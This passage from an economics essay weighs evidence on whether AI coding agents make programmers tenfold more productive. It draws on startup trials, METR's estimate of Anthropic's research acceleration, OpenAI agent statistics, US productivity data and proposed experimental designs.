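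The average startup in the data paid about $1.5 million a year in salaries, more than twice its sales, and had raised $3.1 million in venture funding to make up the difference. Its revenue per employee therefore depends partly on how fast investors want it to grow. A fairer measure of productivity would subtract what the firm buys from others, count contractors' hours and cover the same firm over several years.

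Revenue per employee is a bit more reliable for large, established companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared big American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that heavier users of AI did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The comparison can't establish cause, and most of those years came before coding agents.

### Experiments with entrepreneurs

The biggest problem with these comparisons is that ambitious founders may both use more AI and build better companies. Random assignment solves this problem. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave a random group access to a WhatsApp business adviser that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

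The AI adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with it, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which advice they followed and how. These owners were getting help with decisions, and few would have had any use for code. The result is still relevant to the idea that AI will let almost anyone run a successful company, because it suggests that the owner's judgment matters a lot.

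A newer trial is much closer to the tenfold claim. Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) reports on 515 young, fast-growing startups in an online training program run by the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. All received weekly technical training, including vibe coding, and credits for AI services. In a weekly workshop, a randomly chosen half studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest had ordinary lessons on entrepreneurship.

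| Outcome | Effect of the AI workshops |
| --- | --- |
| Uses of AI that founders reported | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of having paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment that founders wanted | 39.5% less |
| Demand for employees | No change |

The revenue result is striking for such a cheap intervention. But both groups had AI, so the 1.9 ratio reflects the value of knowing where to use it, not the value of having it. The 12% increase in tasks is closer to a productivity multiplier, though a task could be anything from designing a web page to building a product.

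A few successful startups probably account for much of the extra revenue, since the effect was largest at the 90th percentile and above. *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the paper, mentions a chart in which 46.6% of the startups in the AI workshops had some revenue, compared with 48.1% of the others. If those figures are right, the workshops didn't increase the share of startups with revenue, and the difference lies in how much the earners made. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week program without hiring technical staff. When most startups earn little or nothing, a handful like that can raise the average considerably.

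*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the plan registered in advance, lists the main outcomes as the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months later. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The results came out in March 2026, less than six months after the workshops, so they couldn't include survival. The count of AI uses is a little suspect, because the researchers had encouraged one group to look for uses and then relied on what founders reported.

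Even so, this is some of the best evidence that startups can get more out of AI by reorganizing, as the weak-link model predicts. It gives less support to the idea of the one-person company, because founders in the AI workshops wanted less money from investors but wanted to hire just as many people.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

AI laboratories use coding agents more heavily than almost anyone else, and they have models that outsiders can't use. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

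The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines models' scores on many tests of well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

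The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain when the latest internal models are included.

More computing power or a larger staff could also have made the models improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

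A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't mean that researchers have become twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that they must have sped up by much more. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
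2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights the two equally, tripling the rate of discovery through labor alone takes 3², or nine, times as much labor.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor.

Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first two steps and gets a range of 4 to 9. The third step raises the estimate to roughly ten, which Cotra calls very uncertain. This is the strongest argument that a tenfold gain already exists somewhere. Cotra means a literal tenfold gain, as if each researcher had ten days of work time for every calendar day.

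But squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The next table applies the first two steps to three versions of that estimate. The last two rows count only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI:

| Pace of progress compared with before | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Required pace of better algorithms | Required labor multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
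| 2.0 | All of it | 3.0 | 9 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 2.4 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The weights matter as much. The same report would give a multiplier of 3.6, instead of the 6 in the middle row, if labor counted for 70% of the work of discovery, and about 20 if labor counted for 30%. These figures don't yet allow for the third step.

Cotra also points out that Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, close to the calculated tenfold gain. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because developers have badly misjudged their own speed. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

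Even if ten is right, it is a multiplier for AI research at one company. It covers everything researchers do, including thinking of ideas and interpreting experiments. Agents can do much of that work by trial and error because test scores show whether a change has helped. A programmer at a bank rarely gets such clear feedback from customers.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had been running for less time than people worked. The 3.1 figure does not show that research is going three times as fast, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. Hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as hours that lead to a discovery.

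Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person also reached a record in August. OpenAI links this to greater use of agents but adds that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which would let people run more experiments anyway. The per-person figure accounts for hiring more researchers, but not for giving each one more computing power.

Completion rates are closer to a measure of what agents can do. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents had finished, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put it at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

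As a rough calculation, suppose a researcher gives ten three-hour tasks to agents, which finish 46% of them. The researcher spends ten minutes per task on instructions and checking, and does the remaining 5.4 tasks by hand. The 30 hours of work then take about 18, which makes the researcher about 1.7 times as productive. Even if instructions and checking took no time, the agents would have to finish 90% of the tasks to make the researcher ten times as productive.

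This calculation underestimates the benefit of agents in one respect, because a researcher can often rescue a failing agent with a hint instead of starting over. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But the calculation may also overestimate the benefit, because researchers may hand over tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning, so planning still took as long as before.

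Researchers' spending on AI has grown even faster than the completion rate. The median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in the November report, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices to run its own models, but other companies do. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, almost as much as the average startup in Gupta and colleagues' data sells in a year.

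## Software spending, productivity statistics and new industries

A company's spending on AI is revenue for the seller, so AI sales can boom whether or not the buyers get more done. Evidence of an industry-wide gain has to come from other sources. Cheaper programming could lead to new products that customers pay for, more output per hour of work at software firms, or lower prices if competition makes those firms pass on their savings.

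### The companies that sell AI

The clearest new industry is made up of companies that sell AI models, coding tools and the computing power to run them. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's cloud business grew 63% and Amazon's grew 28%, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). The five largest cloud companies were on course to invest over $650 billion that year. Cloud companies' sales also include ordinary computing services. Adding those sales to the model makers' sales would count some money twice, because model makers rent computers from cloud companies.

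These sales are a cost to the customer. A company that pays $100,000 for coding agents adds $100,000 to the seller's revenue, however much time the agents save. If they save $150,000 worth of developers' time, the company gains $50,000. If they save only $60,000 worth, it loses $40,000. The Next Web argues that the huge investments make sense only if customers eventually become more productive.

Repeat purchases are better evidence, since companies tend to drop tools that don't pay for themselves. But many buyers are still spending in the hope of later gains. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 60% of respondents expected their organizations to invest more in AI over the next year, while only 37% reported any effect on profit so far.

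AI has become much cheaper for a given result. Malo and colleagues report that the lowest cost of solving at least 60% of the exercises in one coding benchmark fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 in August 2025. Bills can still rise because companies are using so much more AI. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their organization's use of AI. Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily make software cheaper, because writing the code is only part of the cost.

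### Building software instead of buying it

If programming has become cheap, companies should write more of their own software and buy less. The US national accounts show no such shift up to 2025. Malo and colleagues give the shares of private software investment for packaged and in-house software, and the share for custom software follows by subtraction:

| Type of software | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
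| Packaged, sold to many customers | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom, written to order by another firm | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| In-house, written by the firm's own staff | 14.0% | 13.3% |

In-house software fell as a share of total software investment, but firms may still have spent more on it. The total only had to grow by more than 5.3% over the three years for in-house spending to rise in dollars.

In-house software poses a bigger problem because it isn't sold and so has no market price. The accounts value it by what firms pay their developers. A company that spends $1 million on developers and gets ten internal tools has invested $1 million. If AI lets the same developers build 20 tools the next year, the accounts still record $1 million. If the company instead lays off half of them and still gets ten tools, its recorded investment falls to $500,000. A productivity gain can therefore leave the in-house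 share unchanged or reduce it.

The figures are evidence against a large shift in spending from packaged software to in-house developers, but they provide hardly any evidence about how much those developers produce.

In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped one or more software purchases because coding agents let it build the software itself. The share was 41% in technology companies and 17% in the public sector. However, even a large company counts if it skipped only one purchase, and the question didn't cover how much money the company saved or whether the software it built worked.

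Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey suggests that most software built in-house doesn't replace purchases. Among the 13,338 respondents who built software in-house, 77.3% wrote small scripts and 63.0% made internal tools for their team, but only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Many of these scripts may be useful additions that no one would have paid for.

Malo and colleagues list the costs that determine whether building software makes more sense than buying it. A buyer pays for the subscription, administration and connecting the product to other systems, and becomes tied to one vendor. A builder pays to write, test, host and maintain the software and to move data into it, and bears the cost of any failures.

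Even when AI makes code much cheaper to write, upkeep can make building software more expensive than buying it. In a hypothetical case, a team pays $500 a month for a product, or $18,000 over three years. Writing a replacement by hand costs $40,000 and upkeep costs $300 a month, for a three-year total of $50,800. If AI cuts the cost of writing it to a tenth, or $4,000, the total falls to $14,800 and building is cheaper than subscribing. But if upkeep costs $500 a month, the total is $22,000 and the subscription is still cheaper.

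Paid products have also kept gaining users. Mac users installed Postman, a commercial tool for developers, 63,350 times through the software installation service Homebrew in 2019 and 139,258 times in 2026. Bruno, a free alternative, reached 54% of that second number, but its developers started it before ChatGPT came out.

Freelance marketplaces show a clearer decline in buying. In the second quarter of 2026, Fiverr had 21.9% fewer annual active buyers than a year earlier and 15.5% less marketplace revenue, while Upwork had 4.1% fewer active clients. Both sites sell many services besides programming, and Malo and colleagues don't treat the decline as proof that customers are building their own software. But when a customer uses AI to do a job they would otherwise have paid for, recorded sales fall even though the customer gets more for their money.

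### Twelve applications in about a week

The Craft suite, the open-source attempt to recreate Photoshop, Excel and ten other programs, is the most striking case of fast development. Its developers created all 12 repositories between September 30 and October 7, 2026. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool. The agents had written instructions to work on their own and consult a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords.

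The developers also produced nearly 31,000 test functions. The share of automated runs that succeeded ranged from 47% for the Excel alternative to 87% for the Illustrator one. Some of these runs tested changes that outsiders had only proposed, so a failed run doesn't mean that the published program is broken. The tests also cover only what their writers thought to check, so a program can pass them and still have faults.

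The project rated its own programs 38% to 62% ready for real work, and labelled nine "alpha" and three "pre-alpha", both of which mean early versions. The programs got about halfway in 12 days, but the rest could take longer than another 12 because it may include the slowest work, such as opening every old file correctly and fixing rare crashes.

Downloads passed 4.1 million, but that number includes automatic updates and supporting files. It doesn't show how many people used the programs or how many cancelled a subscription.

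We can't calculate a productivity multiplier from the suite either, because nobody knows how many hours the core team and the 876 outsiders who opened pull requests worked, or how long they would have taken without AI. The suite is good evidence that people with agents can produce a very large body of code in days. It will take much longer to find out whether such code becomes reliable software.

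### The official productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures labor productivity as output per hour worked. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, reports that US productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. One quarter's rate is very noisy. The preliminary estimate was 3.6%. The revision also raised growth over the whole year to 2.4%, from the 2.1% reported in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

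| US measure | Latest growth | Earlier growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per hour, businesses outside farming | 2.4% (year to third quarter of 2026) | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| Output per worker, information sector | 13.7% (year to second quarter of 2026) | 7.7% a year since 2010 |
| Output per hour, software publishers | 12.9% (2025) | 9.7% a year over the long run |
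| Hours worked, computer systems design | −0.2% (2025) | −2.3% (2024) |
| Output per unit of labor and capital, private businesses | 0.8% (2025) | 1.5% (2024) |

Productivity growth across the whole economy is faster than in the weak years before 2019 but close to the average since 1947. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

A tenfold gain in programmers' productivity would barely show in national productivity statistics. If programmers work 2% of all hours in an economy and AI lets them do the same work in a tenth of the time, it frees 1.8% of the hours. The result is a one-time rise of about 1.8% in output per hour. Spread over three years, that adds 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which a data revision or a change in the business cycle could hide. The gain would be larger if the extra software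 made other workers more productive, but that would take longer to appear.

Industry figures are a better test. BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) reports that software publishers' labor productivity rose 12.9% in 2025, the largest gain among 30 service industries. The publishers' output rose 12.1% while hours worked fell 0.7%.

The 2025 increase followed several weak years, however. BLS's *Labor Productivity for Information* gives growth of 2.7% in 2021, 0.5% in 2022, 6.9% in 2023 and 4.0% in 2024. From 2021 through 2025, productivity rose by about 30%. It would have risen by 59% at the long-run rate, so software publishers were still well below their old trend after their best recent year.

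If programming takes half of a publisher's hours and becomes ten times as fast, output per hour should rise by 82% under Amdahl's law, much more than it actually did. Labor cost per unit of output, which should fall if programming gets cheaper, fell by only 0.9% in 2025, compared with a long-run decline of 4.2% a year. Hourly pay rose by 11.9%, which offset nearly all of the productivity gain.

BLS measures output as the industry's sales adjusted for price changes, which could hide some of the gain. If a publisher uses AI to add twice as many features and charges the same, measured output rises only if BLS counts the improvement as a price cut.

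The measure can also make AI look more useful than it is, because BLS doesn't subtract the services that firms buy. As with revenue per employee, replacing staff with equally expensive contractors or AI subscriptions raises the figure without saving any money.

Hours worked in computer systems design, the industry that writes software and runs systems for other companies, fell by 2.3% in 2024 and 0.2% in 2025, according to BLS's *Hours Worked for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. Most of that decline came before coding agents. Fewer hours could mean that programmers got more done or that customers ordered less, so the series can't show a productivity gain without a matching measure of output.

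### What economists make of it

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks the gains from AI have begun. In Fortune (2026), he estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and said the country was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". He added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

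The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) is more tentative, calling it "possible" that AI is behind the sector's 13.7% rise in output per worker. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but in early 2024 its output per worker was about four times that of the whole economy, which gave it roughly 7% of total output. Its growth above its own average would therefore have added around 0.4 percentage points to national productivity growth.

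But the sector includes broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers as well as software. A new data center can greatly increase output with very few additional workers, even if programmers work no faster than before.

The Kansas City Fed found that the sector's gains since the arrival of generative AI had shifted towards data processing and publishing, with computer systems design also contributing. AI coding tools should help most in these industries, which supports Brynjolfsson's view. But these industries also benefit most directly when other companies spend heavily on AI and cloud computing.

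Economists at The Productivity Institute point to causes other than AI. Productivity tends to rise when demand is strong, because firms get more out of the staff they already have. Cuts in federal spending and uncertainty about tariffs may have made firms reluctant to hire, and immigration limits may have left fewer workers available.

The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes a possible measurement error. Employers often include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they give BLS, but leave them out of the insurance records that BLS later uses to correct those counts. If BLS misses people who are still working, it underestimates hours and overestimates output per hour. An undercount of 1% would raise measured productivity by about 1%, nearly half of the past year's growth.

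Much of the disagreement is about total factor productivity, the last row of the table. It divides output by a combination of labor and capital, so buying more computers raises it only if output rises by more than the additional capital would normally explain. BLS (2026) found that output grew 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7%, so total factor productivity grew 0.8% (the figures are rounded). Its growth slowed for the second year in a row.

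Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, contrasts this slowdown with the growth in output per hour. Software investment had grown by 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, and BLS has used it as a stand-in for AI adoption, though most of it must have been for ordinary software. Workers produce more per hour when their employers buy more equipment and software, but the employers have paid for that increase. Total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to a BLS release that Targeted News Service reprints in part.

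These figures fit badly with the idea that productivity gains from AI began to appear in 2025. But they are preliminary and end before most of the 2026 surge in coding activity.

### Adoption without much profit

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 89% said their organization regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only about two in ten said their organization had started using coding agents on a large scale, though the share was 31% at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. More than a third of respondents worked at companies that large, so the results aren't representative of the typical business.

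Among respondents who used AI in their own work, 80% said it made them more productive. But the share of respondents who reported that AI had increased their organization's operating profit was 37%, about the same as in 2025, even though more companies were using AI on a large scale. The share who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and described its value as significant also stayed at about 6%.

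Tinkoff and colleagues treat this as a gap between individual and company gains. Part of the gap may not be real, because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial showed. Part of the rest may come from what companies spend on AI, or from employees not using the time they save to do more work.

Profit is also a poor measure of productivity in a competitive market. If every software company halves its costs and competition then halves prices, customers gain a lot but profits may not rise. Counting the companies with any effect on profit also can't show whether the effect has grown at those companies.

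About a third of respondents whose organizations used AI in software engineering said it had reduced costs there over the past year, and most of those put the reduction at 10% or less. A company whose programmers had become ten times as productive could have cut its programming costs by up to 90%. Some companies may instead have chosen to produce far more for the same money, which would not appear as a cost reduction.

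Job cuts have also been less common than companies expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but a year later 14% said it had.

### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

Economists saw a similar gap with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which became known as Solow's paradox. US productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, after companies had spent years buying computers and changing how they worked.

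The productivity J-curve, an idea that Brynjolfsson helped develop, could explain the delay. A company that adopts a new technology has to train people and redesign its work, an investment that the statistics mostly don't count as output.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. When it adopts AI, ten of them spend a year redesigning the work while the other 90 produce 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10% because the statistics don't count the redesign as output, although it is valuable. The next year all 100 return to production, and the new methods let each of them make 1.2 units. Output rises to 120 units, so measured productivity is a third higher than during the redesign and 20% higher than at the start. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like a J. The statistics understate progress during the dip and overstate it during the recovery, when the company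 benefits from the uncounted redesign.

Many companies are redesigning their work, which fits this account. Nearly three quarters of the most successful 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said they had fundamentally changed how they work because of AI, up from 55% a year earlier. A quarter of the other respondents said the same. But McKinsey selected the 6% by their reported results, so the comparison can't show that redesigning caused their success.

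The J-curve explains a hidden gain of 20% much better than one of 900%. If ten programmers each become ten times as productive, one of them can do all the work the ten did before. For the company's measured output to stay flat, the other nine would have to work on training and reorganization, or write code that the rest of the company can't use. The second possibility, the weak-link problem, could last indefinitely if nobody fixes it.

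The J-curve predicts poor productivity figures at first, so several years of weak growth wouldn't refute it. Tracking companies over time would help show whether the gains are delayed or absent. If they are delayed, companies that adopted AI and reorganized early should pull ahead of similar companies that didn't, and their lead should grow each year. Spending on training and redesign should later fall while output keeps rising, and total factor productivity should grow faster. If there are no gains, early adopters should stay level with the others and eventually cut their AI spending.

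Malo and colleagues propose two tests for software purchases, each with a deadline. By 2028, the share of in-house builders who say they are replacing paid vendors should have risen above 18.6%. By 2031, vendors whose products are easy to copy should be losing customers or cutting prices more than other vendors. If agents keep improving but purchases don't change by then, customers were probably paying for maintenance, support and trust as much as for code.

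## How to test the tenfold claim

"AI makes programmers ten times as productive" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies whose output rises, how to measure it, over what period and compared with what. One such version is that, from March to May 2027, software teams with coding agents will deliver ten times as much accepted work per hour as similar teams without AI.

### Making the claim precise

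A test should fix its list of people at the start, because a change in who is counted can change the result. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code is an average per active contributor, which Kwa notes means anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. That average falls if salespeople start making small changes and rises if occasional contributors stop, even if the engineers are just as productive as before. Kwa doubts that this affected Anthropic's figure much.

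The baseline matters even more, because many developers can now compare a new AI tool only with an older one. If each generation of tools made people 1.3 times as productive as the one before, it would take about nine generations to reach ten times the output of someone working without AI.

Anyone testing the claim also has to specify which of METR's three measures they are using: time saved on the old tasks, time saved on the new ones, or the gain in value.

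Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows how much time savings on new tasks can overstate the productivity gain. Suppose someone uses ChatGPT for five minutes a day to do literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. If we count the time saved, this person does about 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But they would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews, so their output hasn't doubled.

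A good definition of value avoids this problem. In its survey, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. By that definition, a tenfold gain means the team would need ten equally skilled people without AI to replace one person with it.

Records of how people spend their time would help to connect a gain in coding with a gain in the whole job. If coding took a share *s* of the time before AI and becomes *β* times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

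((1 − *s*) + *s* *β*^(*ε* − 1))^(1/(*ε* − 1)),

according to Cunningham, provided that people divide their time sensibly. Here *ε* is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Nobody can observe it directly, but it also determines how much time people will spend on coding once they have AI. Here is what happens if coding took 30% of the time and becomes ten times as fast:

| Elasticity *ε* | Share of time on coding with AI | Total output |
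| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (code can't replace anything else) | 4% | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.6 times |
| 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) | 30% | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 81% | 3.7 times |
| Unlimited (code can replace everything else) | 100% | 10 times |

So if developers become ten times as fast at coding and then spend less of their week on it, their total output has probably less than doubled. The formula assumes that *ε* stays the same however easy code becomes to produce, an assumption Cunningham considers risky for large changes.

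### Choosing an outcome

Outcomes closer to what people want from software are harder to measure:

| Outcome | What it adds | What makes it imprecise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | An exact and immediate count | AI may use more lines for the same function |
| Merged pull requests | Somebody accepted the change | Changes vary in size, and authors may accept their own |
| Planned tasks completed | The team wanted the work before anyone started it | People have to define each task and judge whether it is finished |
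| Releases | Users can get the software | Releases are infrequent and bundle different amounts of work |
| Continued use | Somebody finds the software useful | Marketing matters, and a few hits dominate the total |
| Revenue | Somebody pays for it | Prices, advertising and competitors also affect sales |
| Benefit to users | The purpose of the software | Nobody records it |

Counting pull requests gives minor changes the same weight as critical ones. In an example from Anthropic, a developer might use the company's AI model to write ten pull requests in a day, of which nine are minor changes to documentation and one is a critical change to infrastructure.

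Completed tasks are probably the best main outcome for a study lasting a few months. They are much closer to useful work than code is, and a team finishes enough of them to give a reasonably precise estimate. The team should list its tasks before learning whether it will have AI, as in METR's first trial. Otherwise, it could raise its count by dividing the same work into more tasks.

The test also needs an outcome that can rise tenfold. A team can't complete ten times its usual number of tasks if its list has only three times that number.

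### How many tasks a test needs

Tenfold gains are so large that even a small experiment should detect them. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To detect a multiplier of *k*, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / (ln *k*)²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time. If *σ* is 1, about two thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the typical one. The top of the fraction is then 15.7, which gives:

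| Multiplier to detect | Tasks in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 95 |
| 1.2 | 470 |
| 1.1 | 1,730 |

The formula is only approximate for very small groups, and an exact calculation would give four or five tasks instead of three.

Suppose a trial with 33 tasks in each group finds no difference at all. Its 95% confidence interval would run from 1.6 times as slow with AI to 1.6 times as fast. This would be strong evidence against a tenfold gain on such tasks and moderately strong evidence against a doubling, but hardly any evidence against a 20% gain. Judge's coin-flip trial similarly gave much stronger evidence against a large gain than against a small one.

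A trial needs fewer tasks if it has good forecasts of how long each one will take. Becker and colleagues used developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty, and the width of their confidence interval implies a *σ* of about 0.6 after the adjustment. With that value, detecting a 20% gain takes around 180 tasks in each group instead of 470.

One reason a trial may need more tasks is that AI could help enormously with a few tasks and not at all with the rest. If one task in ten goes ten times as fast and the others don't change, the average change in the logarithm of completion time corresponds to a speedup of only 1.26 times, and a trial needs about 300 tasks in each group to detect it. A small trial can therefore rule out a tenfold gain on typical tasks but could easily miss one on a minority of them.

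Later outcomes also usually change less than earlier ones. Claude Code users opened 146% more pull requests but had only 29% more releases. If the two outcomes varied equally, detecting the gain in releases would take over 12 times as many observations as detecting the gain in pull requests.

Crude measurements can test a tenfold claim. When METR had an AI model estimate how long its staff's work would have taken without AI, the estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones. An error that large would hide a 20% gain but wouldn't make no speedup look like a tenfold one. However, the model tended to guess too high, and more data wouldn't fix that bias.

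### Comparing the designs

A large sample doesn't help if the two groups differ for reasons other than AI. These are the main ways to construct a comparison:

| Design | What it can identify | What can still mislead | If few people will work without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment of tasks | The effect of AI on the time those tasks take | Developers hold back tasks, and bottlenecks elsewhere in the firm stay hidden | Fails, unless it compares two AI tools |
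| Rollout to teams or firms in random order | The effect of a new tool on whole teams | Teams copy each other, and the comparison ends once everyone has the tool | Works well for the next tool |
| Matched event study | How adopters' output changes relative to similar people | Adopters may have been about to get busier anyway | Needs matches from earlier years |
| Exposed and unexposed industries | Whether the gap between them widens | Industries differ in other ways, and the gap misses gains that both share | Still possible |
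| Break in a time series | Whether growth changed, and roughly when | Anything else may have changed at the same time | Still possible |

Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI gives the cleanest answer, but only if people cooperate. One participant in METR's second trial didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

A company can test a new tool without asking anyone to give anything up if it gives the tool to some people before others. In 2024 Alibaba selected 647 customer service workers at random for a trial of an AI agent. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), only the treatment group had the agent for the first 17 days, and then the company gave it to everyone. A software company could do the same with its development teams, but it would need more than 17 days to see much finished software.

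The order in which teams get the tool has to be random, because managers may otherwise start with the most enthusiastic ones. Assigning whole departments is also better than assigning individuals, because if half of a department gets a tool, the other half will probably want it too. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers had 216% higher odds of trying a coding agent if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were already using it.

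If a tool isn't rolled out in random order, researchers have to estimate what adopters would have done without it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues predicted this from the records of engineers who never used the agents. To check the method, they pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025, three months early, and found a change of −1.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result supports the method, but it can't rule out that the adopters happened to get busier in January for some other reason.

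The researchers also compared each engineer's output across different weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. Differences in skill between engineers don't affect this comparison. But people may use agents most in weeks with few meetings and plenty of easy coding, and the researchers don't claim that the agents caused the whole difference.

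Comparisons between companies or industries have a similar problem, and the bias can go in either direction. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites French evidence that companies using AI are more productive largely because productive companies are more likely to adopt it, except for companies that develop their own AI. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* suggests that outside the technology sector, companies with less productive workers may find AI more attractive, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

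A break in a time series is the weakest evidence of cause. Malo and colleagues report that monthly questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell from a peak of 207,000 in March 2014 to 986 in September 2026. Someone who simply compared the years before and after ChatGPT would attribute all of that difference to AI, but the decline began years before ChatGPT.

### When few developers will work without AI

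On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, so developers did not choose when to stop using it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* followed 297 developers who had been using the model and 8,908 who had used only the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%.

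The design is good, but the main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within a week, which had almost no room to rise. That share was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than during the suspension, and the difference was not statistically significant. Around the paper's other model upgrades, developers already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged, so even a perfect model could have raised the share by a factor of only 1.06. In a sample of pull requests, 95% were merged by the developers who wrote them, so a merge rarely showed that anyone else wanted the change.

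The number of pull requests could have changed much more. Fable 5 users opened 4.8 a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so a large loss of output seems unlikely. But the paper had no reliable control group for this count, and the developers could still use Opus 4.8, so the suspension can't show how much more they produce with AI than without it.

Another approach is an encouragement design, which gives everyone access to AI but encourages a random group to use it more. The startup trial in *Mapping AI into Production* was close to this, since all the companies had AI and only half attended the workshops on reorganizing around it.

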